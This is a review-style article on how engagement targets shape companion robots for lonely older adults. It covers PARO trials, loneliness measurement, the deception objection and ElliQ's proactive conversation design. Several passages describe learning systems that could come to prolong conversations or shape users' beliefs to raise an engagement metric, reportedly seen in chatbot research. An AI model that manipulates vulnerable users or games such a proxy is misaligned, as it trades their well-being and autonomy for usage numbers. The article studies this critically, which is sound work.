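# Engagement goals in companion robots for isolated older adults, and their side effects

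## What companion robots for older people do and how engagement becomes a goal

A companion robot is a physical device that interacts socially with a person through speech, movement or touch. Governments, charities and care homes give these robots to older people who live alone or in residential care, hoping to reduce loneliness and support daily routines such as taking medicine. The robots are best at monitoring and prompting, and most do no physical work. Maria Jose Galvez Trigo and Paul Willis of Cardiff University note in *Could robots help tackle loneliness?* (Robohub, 2026) that current systems cannot wash or dress someone, or help them up after a fall.

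A companion robot is of little use to a person who ignores it, so makers and funders watch engagement closely. Engagement is how much and how attentively a person interacts with the robot, measured in exchanges, minutes or observed attention. An engagement goal is any target, script or reward that leads a robot or its maker to seek more interaction. More interaction may help a lonely person, but it may also become over-engagement, which is interaction at a level or in a form that leaves the person worse off.

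### The main types of robot

Robot pets respond to touch with sound and movement. They include the seal PARO, which moves subtly, the livelier dog Aibo, and the dinosaur Pleo. According to *What Does a Meow Mean?* (2026), older adults who are lonely or in cognitive decline prefer familiar cats and dogs, and care more about responsive movement than technical sophistication. At first, robotic cats and dogs went mainly to people with dementia. In 2019, New York City joined a state pilot that also offered them to isolated older people (New York City Department for the Aging, *DFTA Joins State Robotic Pet Trial to Combat Loneliness in Older Adults*, 2019).

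Some companion robots are talking dolls with a child's voice. *Dolls, humanoids and artificial caregivers* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes a woman in a Seoul nursing home holding a doll that asks how she feels and encourages her to eat and take her medicine. In one study of Hyodol, the best-known Korean talking doll, participants spontaneously called it a "grandchild" or "companion", according to the review *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*.

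Tabletop companions sit on a counter or coffee table and talk. ElliQ, from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, has a head that turns towards the speaker and lights up, and a touchscreen for video calls. It also starts conversations. By contrast, much of the talk that passes through the Japanese robot BOCCO emo comes from people. *Effect of social robots in reducing loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports a trial in which the robot carried conversations with human operators and family members and reminded participants of daily tasks.

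Humanoids have a human-like face or body. O'Sullivan describes one with realistic skin in a Chinese residence for older people, where it dances and is one resident's companion, alarm clock and reminder. Most humanoids run for 90 minutes to five hours on a new battery. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) described home robots that are both helpful and lifelike as still "mostly a pipe dream" in June 2026, though some developers were getting closer.

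The type of robot may matter less than one would expect. *Wired for companionship* (Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, 2025) pooled 19 studies with 1,083 older participants and found that robots reduced loneliness overall, more so in institutions than in people's own homes. Robotic pets, humanoids and voice assistants did not differ significantly, but with so few studies of each type, the analysis could easily have missed a real difference.

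### Loneliness and social isolation

Loneliness is the gap a person feels between the social contact they have and the contact they want, so someone in a busy care home can still be lonely. Social isolation means having few contacts, whether or not the person minds. WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) makes the same distinction and estimates that isolation affects up to one in three older adults.

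Researchers usually measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a questionnaire that dates from 1978 and has 20 items in its full version. In the 1980 revision, respondents rate statements such as "I lack companionship" from 1 (never) to 4 (often). Half the statements are positive, such as "I am an outgoing person", and are scored in reverse. Totals range from 20 to 80, with higher scores meaning more loneliness. In *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)*, Russell (1996) evaluated the third version using data from students, nurses, teachers and older people. The items were highly consistent with one another (coefficient alpha of .89 to .94), and scores a year apart correlated at .73.

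Measuring isolation means counting how many people someone sees or speaks to, and how often. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Robots for Ageing Societies* cites a 2017 Japanese survey that took this approach and found that older men living alone converse far less often than older women living alone. Once a talking robot is in the home, the count needs a rule about whether conversations with the robot qualify. The UCLA loneliness scale has no such rule, so a widow who comes to regard the robot as company can truthfully report less loneliness even if she speaks to no more people than before and is just as isolated.

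### Four routes to an engagement goal

Public agencies buy these robots because they have more people living alone than carers to visit them. Over a quarter of Americans aged 60 and over live alone, according to a Pew Research Center report that Lodewick (2022) cites. OECD figures that O'Sullivan relays put the long-term care workforce at 5 workers per 100 people over 65, a ratio that has hardly changed in a decade; to keep current ratios, industrialised countries would need over 60% more workers by 2040. An agency that spends money on this problem has to show results. Surveying loneliness takes effort, while the robot logs its own use automatically, so the usage figure goes into the report to funders. In *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program* (2024), a page urging investment in ElliQ, Intuition Robotics announces a 95% reduction in loneliness and explains it first by saying that users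 engaged with the robot over 30 times a day. The count has become a proxy measure, something easy to count that stands in for what one cares about. A user who talks to the robot less because she has started going out again would lower the average.

Engagement becomes a goal more directly through the robot's scripts. A robot that waits for someone to address it will stay silent in the homes of the most withdrawn people, so designers write interactions that the robot starts, known as proactive interaction. Even a simple rule such as "when someone enters, turn and greet them" raises the number of exchanges, whether or not its writer meant it to do more than make the robot polite. Hyodol's lines go further and present the doll as needing its owner. Simon Coghlan and Jenny Waycott of the University of Melbourne interviewed 16 older people about ElliQ and similar robots. Some found ElliQ's unprompted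 suggestions rude, intrusive or controlling, and one objected to being "told what to do". Others liked the idea of a robot that would talk to them and ease their loneliness.

A robot can learn to prolong conversations without anyone scripting it to do so. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximize a number called the reward. If a developer sets the reward to minutes of conversation, the system tries out different remarks and comes to favor those that precede longer conversations. For example, if a worried question, asked just as the user stands up, keeps her in her chair for another five minutes, the robot will come to ask it more often. This process is poorly documented for robots in older people's homes, and the concern comes mostly from work on chatbots. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *From Reliance to Overreliance* that training a language model on people's ratings can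 create incentives to shape what users believe. A robot that gets its speech from such a model would inherit those incentives.

The maker's income also gives it a reason to want people to keep using the robot. *She was overwhelmed with loneliness after losing her husband of 65 years* (Fry, 2023) reported that ElliQ cost private buyers $250 plus $30 a month, so one year of subscription ($360) brought in more than the sale. A subscriber who has stopped talking to the robot has little reason to keep paying. Government contracts also come up for renewal, and Sweatman (2026), in *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI*, reports that certain US states now subsidise robot companions through public health-care programmes. This does not prove that a company pushes use as high as it can. Dor Skuler, a co-founder of Intuition Robotics, said in WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors*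 (2023) that he would rather have fewer robots out than more, because the wrong user could come to harm.

### The case for seeking engagement

A robot cannot help someone who does not use it, and people stop using many assistive devices. *From abandonment to adoption*, a review of aids for people with low vision, cites research from the 1980s and 1990s that put the overall abandonment rate at around 29%. It also cites rates of up to 78% for hearing aids. The review calls this literature limited and outdated, and the figures do not cover companion robots. Reports on eldercare robots in Japan are more relevant. Barely 10% of the country's care facilities have and use such robots, and some of those used a robot once or twice before putting it in storage, according to Asian Robotics Review, which draws on the ethnographer James Wright. He found that staff had to move, clean, start and supervise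 the robots, and repeatedly explain them to residents. His fieldwork largely predates recent advances in AI, according to Gulf Today's *AI is coming for our aging parents ready or not* (2026).

The novelty of a robot also wears off. *Likable or Intelligent?* (2025), which describes an eight-week home study with older adults, notes in its introduction that motivation to use a robot can decline within the first week. A maker who ignored engagement would probably waste the buyer's money.

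The experience of Marie Defrancesco, an 82-year-old New Yorker whom Fry interviewed, shows how much regular use can help someone. Leg problems kept her at home, and after her sister died she cried every night. Visits from a home health worker and a robotic dog helped, but she said ElliQ changed her life, and her friends noticed the difference. Someone in her position would otherwise spend much of the time with a robot in silence.

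A companion robot may not need much engagement to stay in use. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* follows five women aged 85 to 90 with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis. The robot's replies were often slow, repetitive or off-topic, but the women kept using it for greetings, the date, the weather and a little small talk, and four of the five wanted to continue after the study. Five cases are too few to settle this, but they suggest that a maker worried about abandonment needs a minimum level of use rather than use that always increases.

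### Displacement and the opposite hypothesis

Displacement is a fall in human contact caused by the robot. It can happen because the user withdraws, the family visits less, or the care service cuts human visits.

Martha Lipham, a wheelchair user in a senior living facility in Elmira, New York, told WAMC that she had skipped bingo night to stay in and chat with ElliQ, which she liked more than the other players. This was only one evening, and Lipham already disliked her surroundings and had trouble getting out. Allison Marziliano, who studies loneliness in older adults at the Feinstein Institutes, told the station that the lonelier people are, the less they want to talk to others, so a robot could harm an extremely lonely person's social life. Data on chatbot users point the same way. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which followed users over time, sustained engagement predicted lower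 well-being through less interaction with humans. But those users were not older people with robots, and people may turn to chatbots because their friendships are fading.

Families could withdraw without meaning to. A daughter who used to call every evening because her mother was alone may call less often once a robot says good morning to her mother and asks about her pills. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* reports that older people in London and Osaka, interviewed about a companion robot built on a language model, worried that it could replace human contact. Such interviews don't show how often this happens.

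Care services have a financial incentive to replace visits with robots. New York State planned to place 834 ElliQ robots at a cost of $1.4 million over two years, or about $840 per robot per year. At the median US direct care wage that Fry quotes, $15.43 an hour, the same money would pay for about 54 hours of a carer's time, or roughly one hour a week, before travel and overheads. A manager under pressure could come to regard a client with a robot as covered, even without believing that the robot is as good as a visitor. Greg Olsen, who heads the state's Office for the Aging, says that the robots "enhance—and not replace" people, and that he cannot supply a visitor on demand. A robot displaces no one if no visitor was ever available, but if a client already has a weekly visit, the only way to check his claim is to count visits before and after the robot arrives.

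Some researchers expect that a robot can lead people back to human contact rather than displace it. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a study in which 34 people over 50 who lived alone received an Amazon Echo smart speaker and were asked to use it for at least 30 minutes a day. One of them, a man with mild cognitive impairment, used it to video-call a niece he had not seen for a long time. Loneliness fell slightly over three months, and fell more among those with a video model. The study set an explicit engagement goal, but the call to the niece counted towards the 30 minutes. It would not have counted if the goal had covered only talking to the device.

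*Beyond Usability* (2026), a study of home robots for autistic children, judges a robot by whether its users re-engage with people. Over eight weeks, continued use reduced the children's anxiety, but this benefit did not consistently carry over into their social lives. In several cases, children initiated more social contact after the robot was withdrawn. This finding has limited application to isolated older adults, many of whom have no equivalent of the classmates and parents children can turn to when the robot is gone.

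### Dependence, fondness and useful reliance

Dependence is reliance on the robot that causes distress when it is absent or crowds out other activities and relationships. Affection alone does not meet that definition. Dorothy Elicati, an 84-year-old widow, told Fry that she loves ElliQ, but she also loves people and doesn't tell the robot anything too personal. Missing a robot is not enough either. *Critical Insights about Robots for Mental Wellbeing* (2025) reports that many participants missed the robot when a study ended and that some felt sad, as people do at the end of most things they enjoy. Reactions to the closure of Soulmate, a companion app, were more severe. Nguyen and colleagues cite users who described losing a relationship and reported grief, anxiety and sleep problems.

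Useful reliance is different again. When Elicati fell in her television room, she called out and ElliQ dialled her neighbour and then her daughter, which brought people to her. She would be less safe without the robot, as she might be without her glasses, but a different alarm could do the same job.

Hours of use do not show whether someone relies too heavily on a companion robot. Nguyen and colleagues say reliance becomes overreliance when it is compulsive, exclusive or reduces autonomy. In 114 conversations between adults and companion chatbots, they found at least one behaviour related to overreliance in 63.2% and observable harm in 10.5%, so treating every such behaviour as harm would raise many false alarms. Exclusivity is especially hard to interpret in isolated older people. Someone who otherwise speaks to nobody all day relies exclusively on the robot from the first morning, even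 though it has displaced nothing. The relevant question is whether that person has dropped a phone call, an outing or a pastime that they kept up before the robot arrived.

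## PARO, a robot seal tested against a plush toy

Researchers have studied PARO more than any other robot pet. A team in Australia compared it with the same seal with its robotic features switched off, to separate the comfort of a soft object from the effect of a machine that responds. The team also measured engagement separately from mood and agitation, which makes the study relevant to engagement goals.

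### How PARO works

Takanori Shibata of Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology modelled PARO on a baby harp seal. The robot is 57 cm long and weighs 2.55 kg, a little less than most newborn babies. The Australian trial's registry entry, *Effect of an interactive therapeutic robotic animal on engagement, mood states, agitation* (ANZCTR, 2014), lists sensors for sound, light, temperature and touch. When someone strokes PARO, it moves its tail and flippers and opens its eyes, but it cannot crawl. It sounds like a real seal pup, learns its name and the words its owner uses often, and is active by day and asleep at night.

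PARO's script also includes an engagement goal. According to the registry entry, PARO cries if it does not get enough attention. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also gradually adopts more affectionate gestures and sounds towards its user. Both features encourage a person to keep holding PARO, though neither means that it learns to make its sessions longer.

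### The Australian trial

*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports a study of 415 people with dementia in 28 care facilities around Brisbane. The researchers randomised whole facilities so that residents would not come across another group's seal. Nine facilities (138 residents) received PARO, ten (140) received the switched-off seal, which they call the plush toy, and nine (137) continued with usual care.

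Residents in the two seal groups had a 15-minute session on three afternoons a week for 10 weeks. A research assistant handed over the seal with the same short introduction each time, let the resident do as they liked with it, and collected it at the end. In earlier PARO studies, someone had encouraged residents to interact, which made it hard to separate the effect of the robot from that of human company. Residents attended an average of 25.8 of 30 sessions with PARO and 24.1 with the plush toy.

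The assistants filmed each resident for half an hour at a time, first before the trial began and then in weeks 1, 5, 10 and 15. In the seal groups, they filmed the 15 minutes before a session and the 15-minute session itself. Coders timed each behaviour and emotion, and the researchers subtracted the score before the session from the score during it. Care staff also completed a short form of the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory, rating how often a resident had shown each of 14 agitated behaviours over the past two weeks. Totals run from 14 to 70, and higher totals mean more agitation.

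The table gives the adjusted differences between groups after 10 weeks. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference (P below .05). Usual care involved no object, so the engagement scores compare only the two seals.

| Outcome | PARO minus plush toy | PARO minus usual care | Plush toy minus usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 13.06* | – | – |
| Talking positively | 3.61* | – | – |
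| Positive behaviour towards the seal | 6.34 | – | – |
| Using the seal to engage socially | 1.22 | – | – |
| Pleasure | 0.79 | 1.12* | 0.32 |
| Neutral expression (lower is better) | 0.50 | −3.09* | −3.58* |
| Reduction in agitation, on film | 1.28 | 3.33* | 2.05 |
| Agitation questionnaire (lower is better) | −0.99 | −1.89 | −0.90 |

PARO did better than the plush toy only at encouraging engagement. It had a medium effect on looking (0.61 standard deviations) and a small effect on talking (0.29). Neither mood nor agitation differed significantly between the two seals. An older and smaller study, *Comparison of Verbal and Emotional Responses of Elderly People with Mild/Moderate Dementia* (Takayanagi, Kirita and Shibata, 2014), compared PARO with a stuffed lion. People talked more to PARO, but both groups interacted more with staff, according to the review *Ageing society and the challenge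 for social robotics*.

PARO beat usual care on pleasure and on agitation observed on video, but the plush toy did not. The direct comparison between the two seals, which tests whether the robotics made the difference, showed no significant difference. The seals may still differ, because the confidence interval for the difference in pleasure runs from −0.15 to 1.74, which includes a gain larger than PARO's over usual care.

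PARO gave more pleasure than the plush toy in week 1, but the gap shrank from 5.51 to 1.62 by week 5 and was no longer significant. Within the PARO group, the pleasure score fell by more than half between week 1 and week 10, from 6.15 to 2.71, while the score for looking at the seal fell by only a quarter, from 27.9 to 20.8. A maker who tracked only attention would therefore have underestimated how much the pleasure declined.

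Residents with PARO also showed more anger than those in usual care in weeks 1 and 5. When the researchers reviewed the films, they found that the anger came from a small group and was not directed at the seal. Some residents were angry because PARO interrupted what they were doing, others because fellow residents kept handling it or because the assistant took it away. Moyle and colleagues call this a possible adverse effect. By week 15, five weeks after the sessions ended, they found little sign of lasting benefit.

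### Why the films and the questionnaire disagreed

PARO reduced agitation compared with usual care on film, but the staff questionnaire showed no difference between the three groups. The most likely reason is that the two measures covered different periods. The film measure compared 15 minutes with the seal to the 15 minutes before. The questionnaire covered two weeks, during which a resident spent at most 90 minutes with PARO. If the seal calmed people only while they held it, the effect would appear on film but not in the questionnaire.

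Moyle and colleagues offer two other explanations: some agitation comes from unmet needs that a robot cannot address, and staff may have missed real improvements. Many staff also did not complete the questionnaire, especially in week 10, and the paper's average changes cover only 209 of the 415 residents. The researchers filled gaps by carrying forward each resident's last score, which assumes the resident did not change and so can hide a difference. Among the 209, agitation fell by 2.66 points with PARO and 1.68 with the plush toy, and rose by 1.22 under usual care. These differences could be due to chance.

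Each coder coded films of only one group, so a difference in coders' habits could look like a difference between groups. Close agreement between coders makes this less worrying.

Jones, Moyle and colleagues (2018) analysed the PARO group in *Does Cognitive Impairment and Agitation in Dementia Influence Intervention Effectiveness?* and found that severely agitated residents responded poorly. They recommend PARO only for people with low to moderate agitation, which excludes many of the residents a care home would most want to use it with.

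### Whether engagement is a benefit in itself

Moyle and colleagues named engagement as a primary outcome alongside mood and agitation, and PARO was more engaging than the plush toy. The result is much less favourable if engagement matters only because it helps residents feel better. In week 10, residents with PARO looked at it more than twice as much as others looked at the plush toy, but they were not measurably happier or calmer than that group. A company therefore cannot use minutes of attention as evidence that its robot improves mood.

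Pooled results show a similar gap between people's interaction with a robot and their broader well-being. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* describes an analysis of 14 studies of robots and lifelike dolls that found improvements in observed social interaction and positive mood, but not in depression or quality of life. A 2026 review, *Systematic review of the efficacy of pharmacological and non-pharmacological interventions*, found seven studies of robots and quality of life in dementia. Two reported a significant improvement, and one trial with a PARO group reported a significant decline.

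For people with apathy, the loss of interest and initiative that often accompanies dementia, there is a good argument that engagement is itself a benefit rather than a proxy for one, because it relieves the symptom of withdrawal. Outside the sessions, the Australian residents mostly sat, walked aimlessly, lay down or slept. For people in that state, looking at a seal and speaking to it is already an improvement, even if they don't smile. *Evaluating a co-developed pet robot intervention and implementation for residents with dementia* also notes that care homes offer such residents few meaningful activities.

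The reply is convincing for the people it describes. It supports moving someone from no engagement to some, for 45 minutes a week in this trial, but gives no reason to keep increasing engagement after that. It is also not very clear that the most withdrawn people respond. Jones and colleagues found that residents with milder cognitive impairment looked at PARO more and enjoyed it more. *A Pilot Randomized Trial of a Companion Robot for People With Dementia* (Liang, Piroth and colleagues, 2017) reports that in a Spanish trial, PARO and a humanoid robot both seemed to reduce apathy in advanced dementia, but PARO also seemed to increase irritation. The argument also doesn't apply as easily to a widow at home without dementia, who could give the same attention to a telephone call.

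### Loneliness, group sessions and live dogs

The Australian trial did not measure loneliness. On that question, supporters of PARO most often cite an earlier trial in Auckland. Robinson, MacDonald and colleagues, in *The psychosocial effects of a companion robot* (2013), randomised 40 residents of a care facility to either normal activities or hour-long PARO sessions twice a week for 12 weeks. Loneliness fell significantly in the PARO group compared with the control group. Residents also talked to and touched PARO more than they did the facility's dog, and more of them joined in conversation about the robot.

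The study's design doesn't show how much of this was due to the robot. Staff ran the sessions in groups, and residents passed PARO round and talked. An hour of conversation twice a week could ease loneliness by itself, although the control group also had sociable activities such as bingo and bus trips. The sample was also small, with 17 residents in each group of the main comparison, according to *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*. If PARO worked by giving people something to discuss, that would be evidence against displacement, but it would be weak evidence about how a robot affects someone who is alone with it.

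Banks, Willoughby and Banks (2008), in *Animal-assisted therapy and loneliness in nursing homes*, compared Sony's robot dog Aibo with a living dog. For eight weeks, 42 nursing-home residents received weekly half-hour visits from one of the dogs, or no visits. Loneliness on the UCLA scale fell in both visited groups compared with the group that had no visits. Residents became attached to both dogs, even though Aibo stayed in its cradle throughout. Some of the benefit may have come from the person who brought the dog. Reviewers disagree about the strength of the design. *What are the effects of animals on the health and wellbeing* classes the study as non-randomised, whereas Abbott, Orr and colleagues (2019), in *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents*, treat it as a randomised trial.

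Abbott and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of robot pets in care homes. Residents and staff described less loneliness and depression and a better quality of life, but the pooled trials showed no significant effect on any of the three. Agitation did fall with PARO. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash's later analysis, which covered all types of robot, found less loneliness. The two reviews are compatible if robot pets have a modest effect that a handful of small trials could not detect.

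### More sessions, and what happened when PARO left

Inoue and colleagues, who included PARO's inventor, tested whether more time with the robot helps. In six Japanese group homes for people with dementia, staff put PARO on a table in the common room for an hour, once or three times a week, for a month. The analysis covered 85 residents. Staff in the homes with three weekly sessions reported a larger fall in the burden of care, by 3.29 points. The severity of residents' symptoms also improved more, by 1.98 points, but this difference was not statistically significant (P = .068).

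Several things weaken the result. The trial had no comparison home without PARO, the staff who scored the outcomes knew how often residents used it, and the pandemic stopped the trial early. Residents in the three-session group also had milder symptoms from the start. Staff showed the clearest benefit, possibly just because residents were occupied for more hours. That still has some value, since exhausted carers give worse care. But the researchers did not measure staff contact with residents, so the trial cannot show whether PARO replaced any of it. Moyle and colleagues say that PARO should not replace staff time and should fill periods when staff are busy elsewhere.

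Liang and colleagues studied PARO in people's homes. They recruited 30 pairs in Auckland, each a person with dementia and a family carer, and lent half of the pairs a PARO for six weeks. Eight of the people with dementia spent at least 10 minutes a day with it, seven of them more than half an hour. One carer said her relative, usually anxious in the mornings, was no longer distressed at being left alone when she had PARO. But many carers felt they had to supervise, and one person kept switching the robot off.

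After six weeks the researchers took the robots back. By then, depressive symptom scores had fallen in both groups, from 6.38 to 4.77 with PARO and from 8.27 to 4.91 without it. Six weeks later the PARO group's score had risen to 7.77, while the control group's had barely changed, at 5.18. Liang and colleagues suggest that PARO had lifted people's mood and that removing it undid the effect. The claim that PARO lifted mood is doubtful, since the control group improved at least as much without a robot.

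The rise after removal is more troubling, because dependence on the robot would produce the same pattern. But the groups had only 13 and 11 people, so a few participants having bad months could also have caused it. The average also stayed below 10, the level above which the scale indicates a probable depressive episode. Still, a care service that lends robots for a fixed period should check on people after collecting the robots.

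### Cheaper cats and dogs

PARO costs about £5,000, and a Joy for All robotic cat or dog costs around £100. Hannah Bradwell and her team tested the Joy for All pets in eight Cornish care homes over eight months, enrolling 83 residents. Four homes received a cat and a dog immediately and the other four waited four months, which gave the researchers a comparison period, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Exploring Use of Companion Robot Pets for Older Adults in Care Homes*.

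The University of Plymouth's *Hannah Bradwell care robots* reports that residents with the robot pets had fewer neuropsychiatric symptoms, including depression, anxiety and apathy. Interaction was more common among lonely residents and those with moderate or severe dementia, contrary to the pattern Jones and colleagues found for PARO. Residents used the pets mainly for entertainment, but Bradwell sees the activity itself as valuable and links less apathy and more engagement to a better quality of life. However, everyone in the trial knew which homes had robots, and there was no plush toy for comparison. Part of the trial also took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when residents could not have visitors, and the robots may help less when families can visit.

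Steven Albert and colleagues tested the same kind of pet in private homes in the Pittsburgh area, in a pilot published as *Effect of a robot pet companion on the mood of older adults* (*American Journal of Geriatric Psychiatry*, December 2025). They enrolled 50 older people with their carers and gave half of them a robotic cat, dog, kitten or puppy for four weeks. Positive emotion scores rose from 40.7 to 45.9 in the group with pets and fell from 43.7 to 41.6 in the group without, according to Psychiatric News Alert's *Robot Pets May Improve Positive Affect in Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (2025). The two changes differ by 7.3 points. Negative emotions did not differ between the groups.

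Carers gave these scores, and they could see whether there was a robot in the house. The older people never rated their own mood. The pet group also started 3 points lower, so some of its rise may be a return to normal. The carers' descriptions are perhaps more informative than the scores. Even people who did not interact with their pet talked about it, showed it to others and invited them to try it. A counter inside the robot would have recorded little use by its owner and missed the added human contact. Albert and colleagues propose comparing the pets with a simple stuffed animal next, as Moyle's team did with PARO.

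### The objection that robot pets deceive

In *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006), the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow argued that it is unethical to replace real social contact with a robot's imitation of it. Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey, in *Granny and the Robots* (2012), listed deception and infantilisation among six ethical concerns about robots in elder care. The deception objection is roughly that PARO's cries and gestures look like signs of feeling, but PARO feels nothing. If a person is comforted by believing the seal loves her, her comfort depends on a mistake about one of her relationships. Whoever gave her the robot has encouraged that mistake, and dementia may prevent her from ever correcting it. Most people want to be loved, and would not be satisfied with the impression of love if they knew it was false.

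A case from the Cornish trial closely fits this description. One resident, who had owned a Labrador before she moved into the home, was drawn to the robot dog because she thought it was her pet. A manager there said she became calmer and happier. Sparrow and Sparrow would not consider her happiness enough to justify using the robot.

Many users are not deceived, however. Abbott and colleagues quote a resident who knew that PARO was "an inanimate object" but said that she "can't help but love her". Two people in Liang's trial dismissed it as "just a toy". People can take comfort in PARO without believing it is alive, just as they can cry at a film they know is fiction. The objection therefore applies only to people who cannot keep in mind that PARO is not alive.

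Telling people that a companion is a robot does not always stop them from believing that it loves them. Florida Atlantic University's *Cat's Meow* describes how researchers at an adult day centre in Florida gave robotic cats to people with mild to moderate dementia and told them that the cats were robots. The participants' mood, behaviour and cognition still improved. But The New Daily's *Dementia patients can make loving and therapeutic connections with robot cats* (2021) reports that patients still believed the robots loved them.

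For people with advanced dementia, defenders can reply that correcting a mistaken belief may be cruel. Telling the woman in Cornwall that her dog was a machine might have upset her, perhaps repeatedly, without any lasting benefit. Some care homes already give residents dolls for comfort, and some residents believe the dolls are real babies. A critic can answer that leaving someone's mistake alone is different from giving her a device built to cause it. That objection has some force, but giving her a robot dog without presenting it as her Labrador is closer to giving her a doll than to lying to her.

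In the trial by Moyle and colleagues, a switched-off PARO did about as well on mood as the working robot, as far as the trial could show. A care home can therefore provide much of the comfort without simulated feelings. The movements and cries mostly increase residents' attention, so they are justified only if that attention is worth having, which is plausible for an apathetic resident. Crying for attention is harder to defend than responding to touch because it signals a need that the machine doesn't have, and the resident may feel obliged to meet it. The trial tested PARO only fully on or fully off, so it can't show how much engagement would remain if PARO never cried.

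## ElliQ, a home robot that starts conversations

PARO cries when nobody strokes it, but a care worker can put it away. ElliQ stays on one person's table all day, often with nobody else in the home, and its software determines when it starts a conversation. Researchers have compared PARO with a switched-off PARO and with no robot, but most of the evidence on ElliQ comes from usage data and surveys that its maker, Intuition Robotics, collected.

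### How ElliQ chooses when to speak

Intuition Robotics has not published a full technical account of how ElliQ starts conversations, but its interviews, blog posts and papers describe most of the process, which begins with sensing. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) explains that the robot uses a camera and a microphone to judge when to start an interaction. Dor Skuler, the company's chief executive, is one of the paper's eight authors. ElliQ cannot leave its table, so it can only start a conversation with someone who comes within range.

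ElliQ interrupts users to pursue goals they have set, such as exercising more, learning new things or keeping on top of a health problem, Skuler said in *Emotional intelligence is ElliQ's core strength, says Intuition Robotics* (Wessling, 2025). Human experts also write rules, called policies, about what the robot may do in a given situation. For example, ElliQ can suggest a run, but only before 10 a.m. and only as the first interaction of the day, Skuler said in *Intuition Robotics raises $36M for cognitive agents for seniors, smart vehicles* (Demaitre, 2020). Within these rules, the software compares possible activities by their estimated probability of success. A dashboard let developers watch it compare three activities.

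The software then combines many signals into a confidence score for whether this is the right moment to interrupt, and the score determines how directly ElliQ does so. At its most intrusive, ElliQ turns to the user and starts talking. At a lower level, it turns on a light or flashes something on its screen, which a person can ignore without feeling rude.

The user's responses affect ElliQ's later choices, and over time it "drifts" towards whatever suits its user. In 2020 the company told Demaitre that it combined the expert-written policies with hierarchical reinforcement learning. Such systems generally learn at more than one level. A higher level picks an aim, such as getting the user to exercise, and a lower level picks the steps towards it, such as a joke followed by a suggestion.

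According to Intuition Robotics' *Helping Seniors Cope with Loneliness*, a blog post with data from spring 2020, ElliQ also starts a second interaction as soon as a user has responded to the first. In the morning, for example, it asks how the user slept and then offers an inspirational quote or an activity. The company's stated goal is "to keep users engaged for longer".

Large language models now generate some of what ElliQ says. By January 2026, the company had added what it calls a "relationship orchestrator" to coordinate several of these models, according to Oitzman and Demaitre (2026), in *Negotiating independence*.

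Conversations with ElliQ can be charming. OPB's *Would you leave grandma with a companion robot?* (2023) describes a widow on Washington State's Pacific coast who sometimes asks ElliQ out for coffee. ElliQ suggested Venice, then played café music and showed gondolas on its screen while she drank from her own cup.

### The unpublished reward

Intuition Robotics has not published the reward that ElliQ's reinforcement learning system uses. The phrase "probability of success" could refer to the user agreeing to a walk or taking it. ElliQ's microphone can pick up her agreement at once, but a robot on a table cannot see whether she takes the walk, so agreement would be much easier to use as the reward. A system that learned from agreement would get better at making suggestions people accept, whether or not they benefit. In spring 2020, users were much more likely to accept conversation or a mindfulness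 exercise than games, music or videos, so such a system would probably come to offer more conversation.

*Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* (2024) notes that it is unclear how ElliQ learns, because the software is proprietary. The company updates the software every three to four weeks. It is also unclear whether ElliQ kept its 2020 reinforcement learning when it moved to language models. The company also wanted to run A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. If developers kept whichever version people talked to more, ElliQ would move towards higher engagement even without a reward function.

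The best clue is how the company measures trust, which it describes as a central metric, according to Oitzman and Demaitre. Broadbent and colleagues write that trust between user and robot can be classified by the frequency, variety, consistency and depth of the user's interactions with ElliQ. By that definition, a user who starts going out more and talks to ElliQ less would appear to trust it less. This does not show that the company rewards its software for longer conversations. Developers can limit such a reward in several ways, but outsiders cannot check whether ElliQ's developers have done so.

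### How much people use ElliQ

The only public figures on how often people interact with ElliQ are averages, and all of them come from the company or New York State. Fry (2023) reported 33.6 interactions a day in Fortune. *Lonely New York Seniors Turn To Talking Robots For Company* (2026), which the local news site Hoodline produced with AI assistance, repeats state figures for active users that may be older than the article. Intuition Robotics put the average above 55 on its website in December 2026.

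| Date of report or data | Interactions per day | Further details | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 8 | ElliQ started at least 2; 6 minutes a day, excluding music and similar content | Demaitre |
| April–May 2020 | 6.3 | ElliQ started 3.6 | Intuition Robotics |
| September 2023 | 33.6 | – | Fortune |
| September 2025 | – | ElliQ started about 60% | Wessling |
| January 2026 | 45 | – | Oitzman and Demaitre |
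| March 2026 | 37 | 23 minutes a day, active New York users | Hoodline |
| December 2026 | Over 55 | – | Intuition Robotics |

The count has risen almost ninefold since spring 2020, but the rise is hard to interpret. In the New York figures, 37 interactions in 23 minutes averages about 37 seconds each, so an interaction is often little more than a question and an answer. The company may also have changed how it counts. Better conversation from language models or a change in who has the robot could explain part of the rise.

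The share of interactions that ElliQ starts has hardly changed, from 57% in spring 2020 to about 60% in 2025. If that share still held in January 2026, users were starting about 18 interactions a day, compared with 2.7 in 2020. This fits what the company noticed in its beta tests. The more ElliQ greeted people and started conversations, the more they began to talk to it unprompted. For example, people who had got used to ElliQ saying good morning started to say it first.

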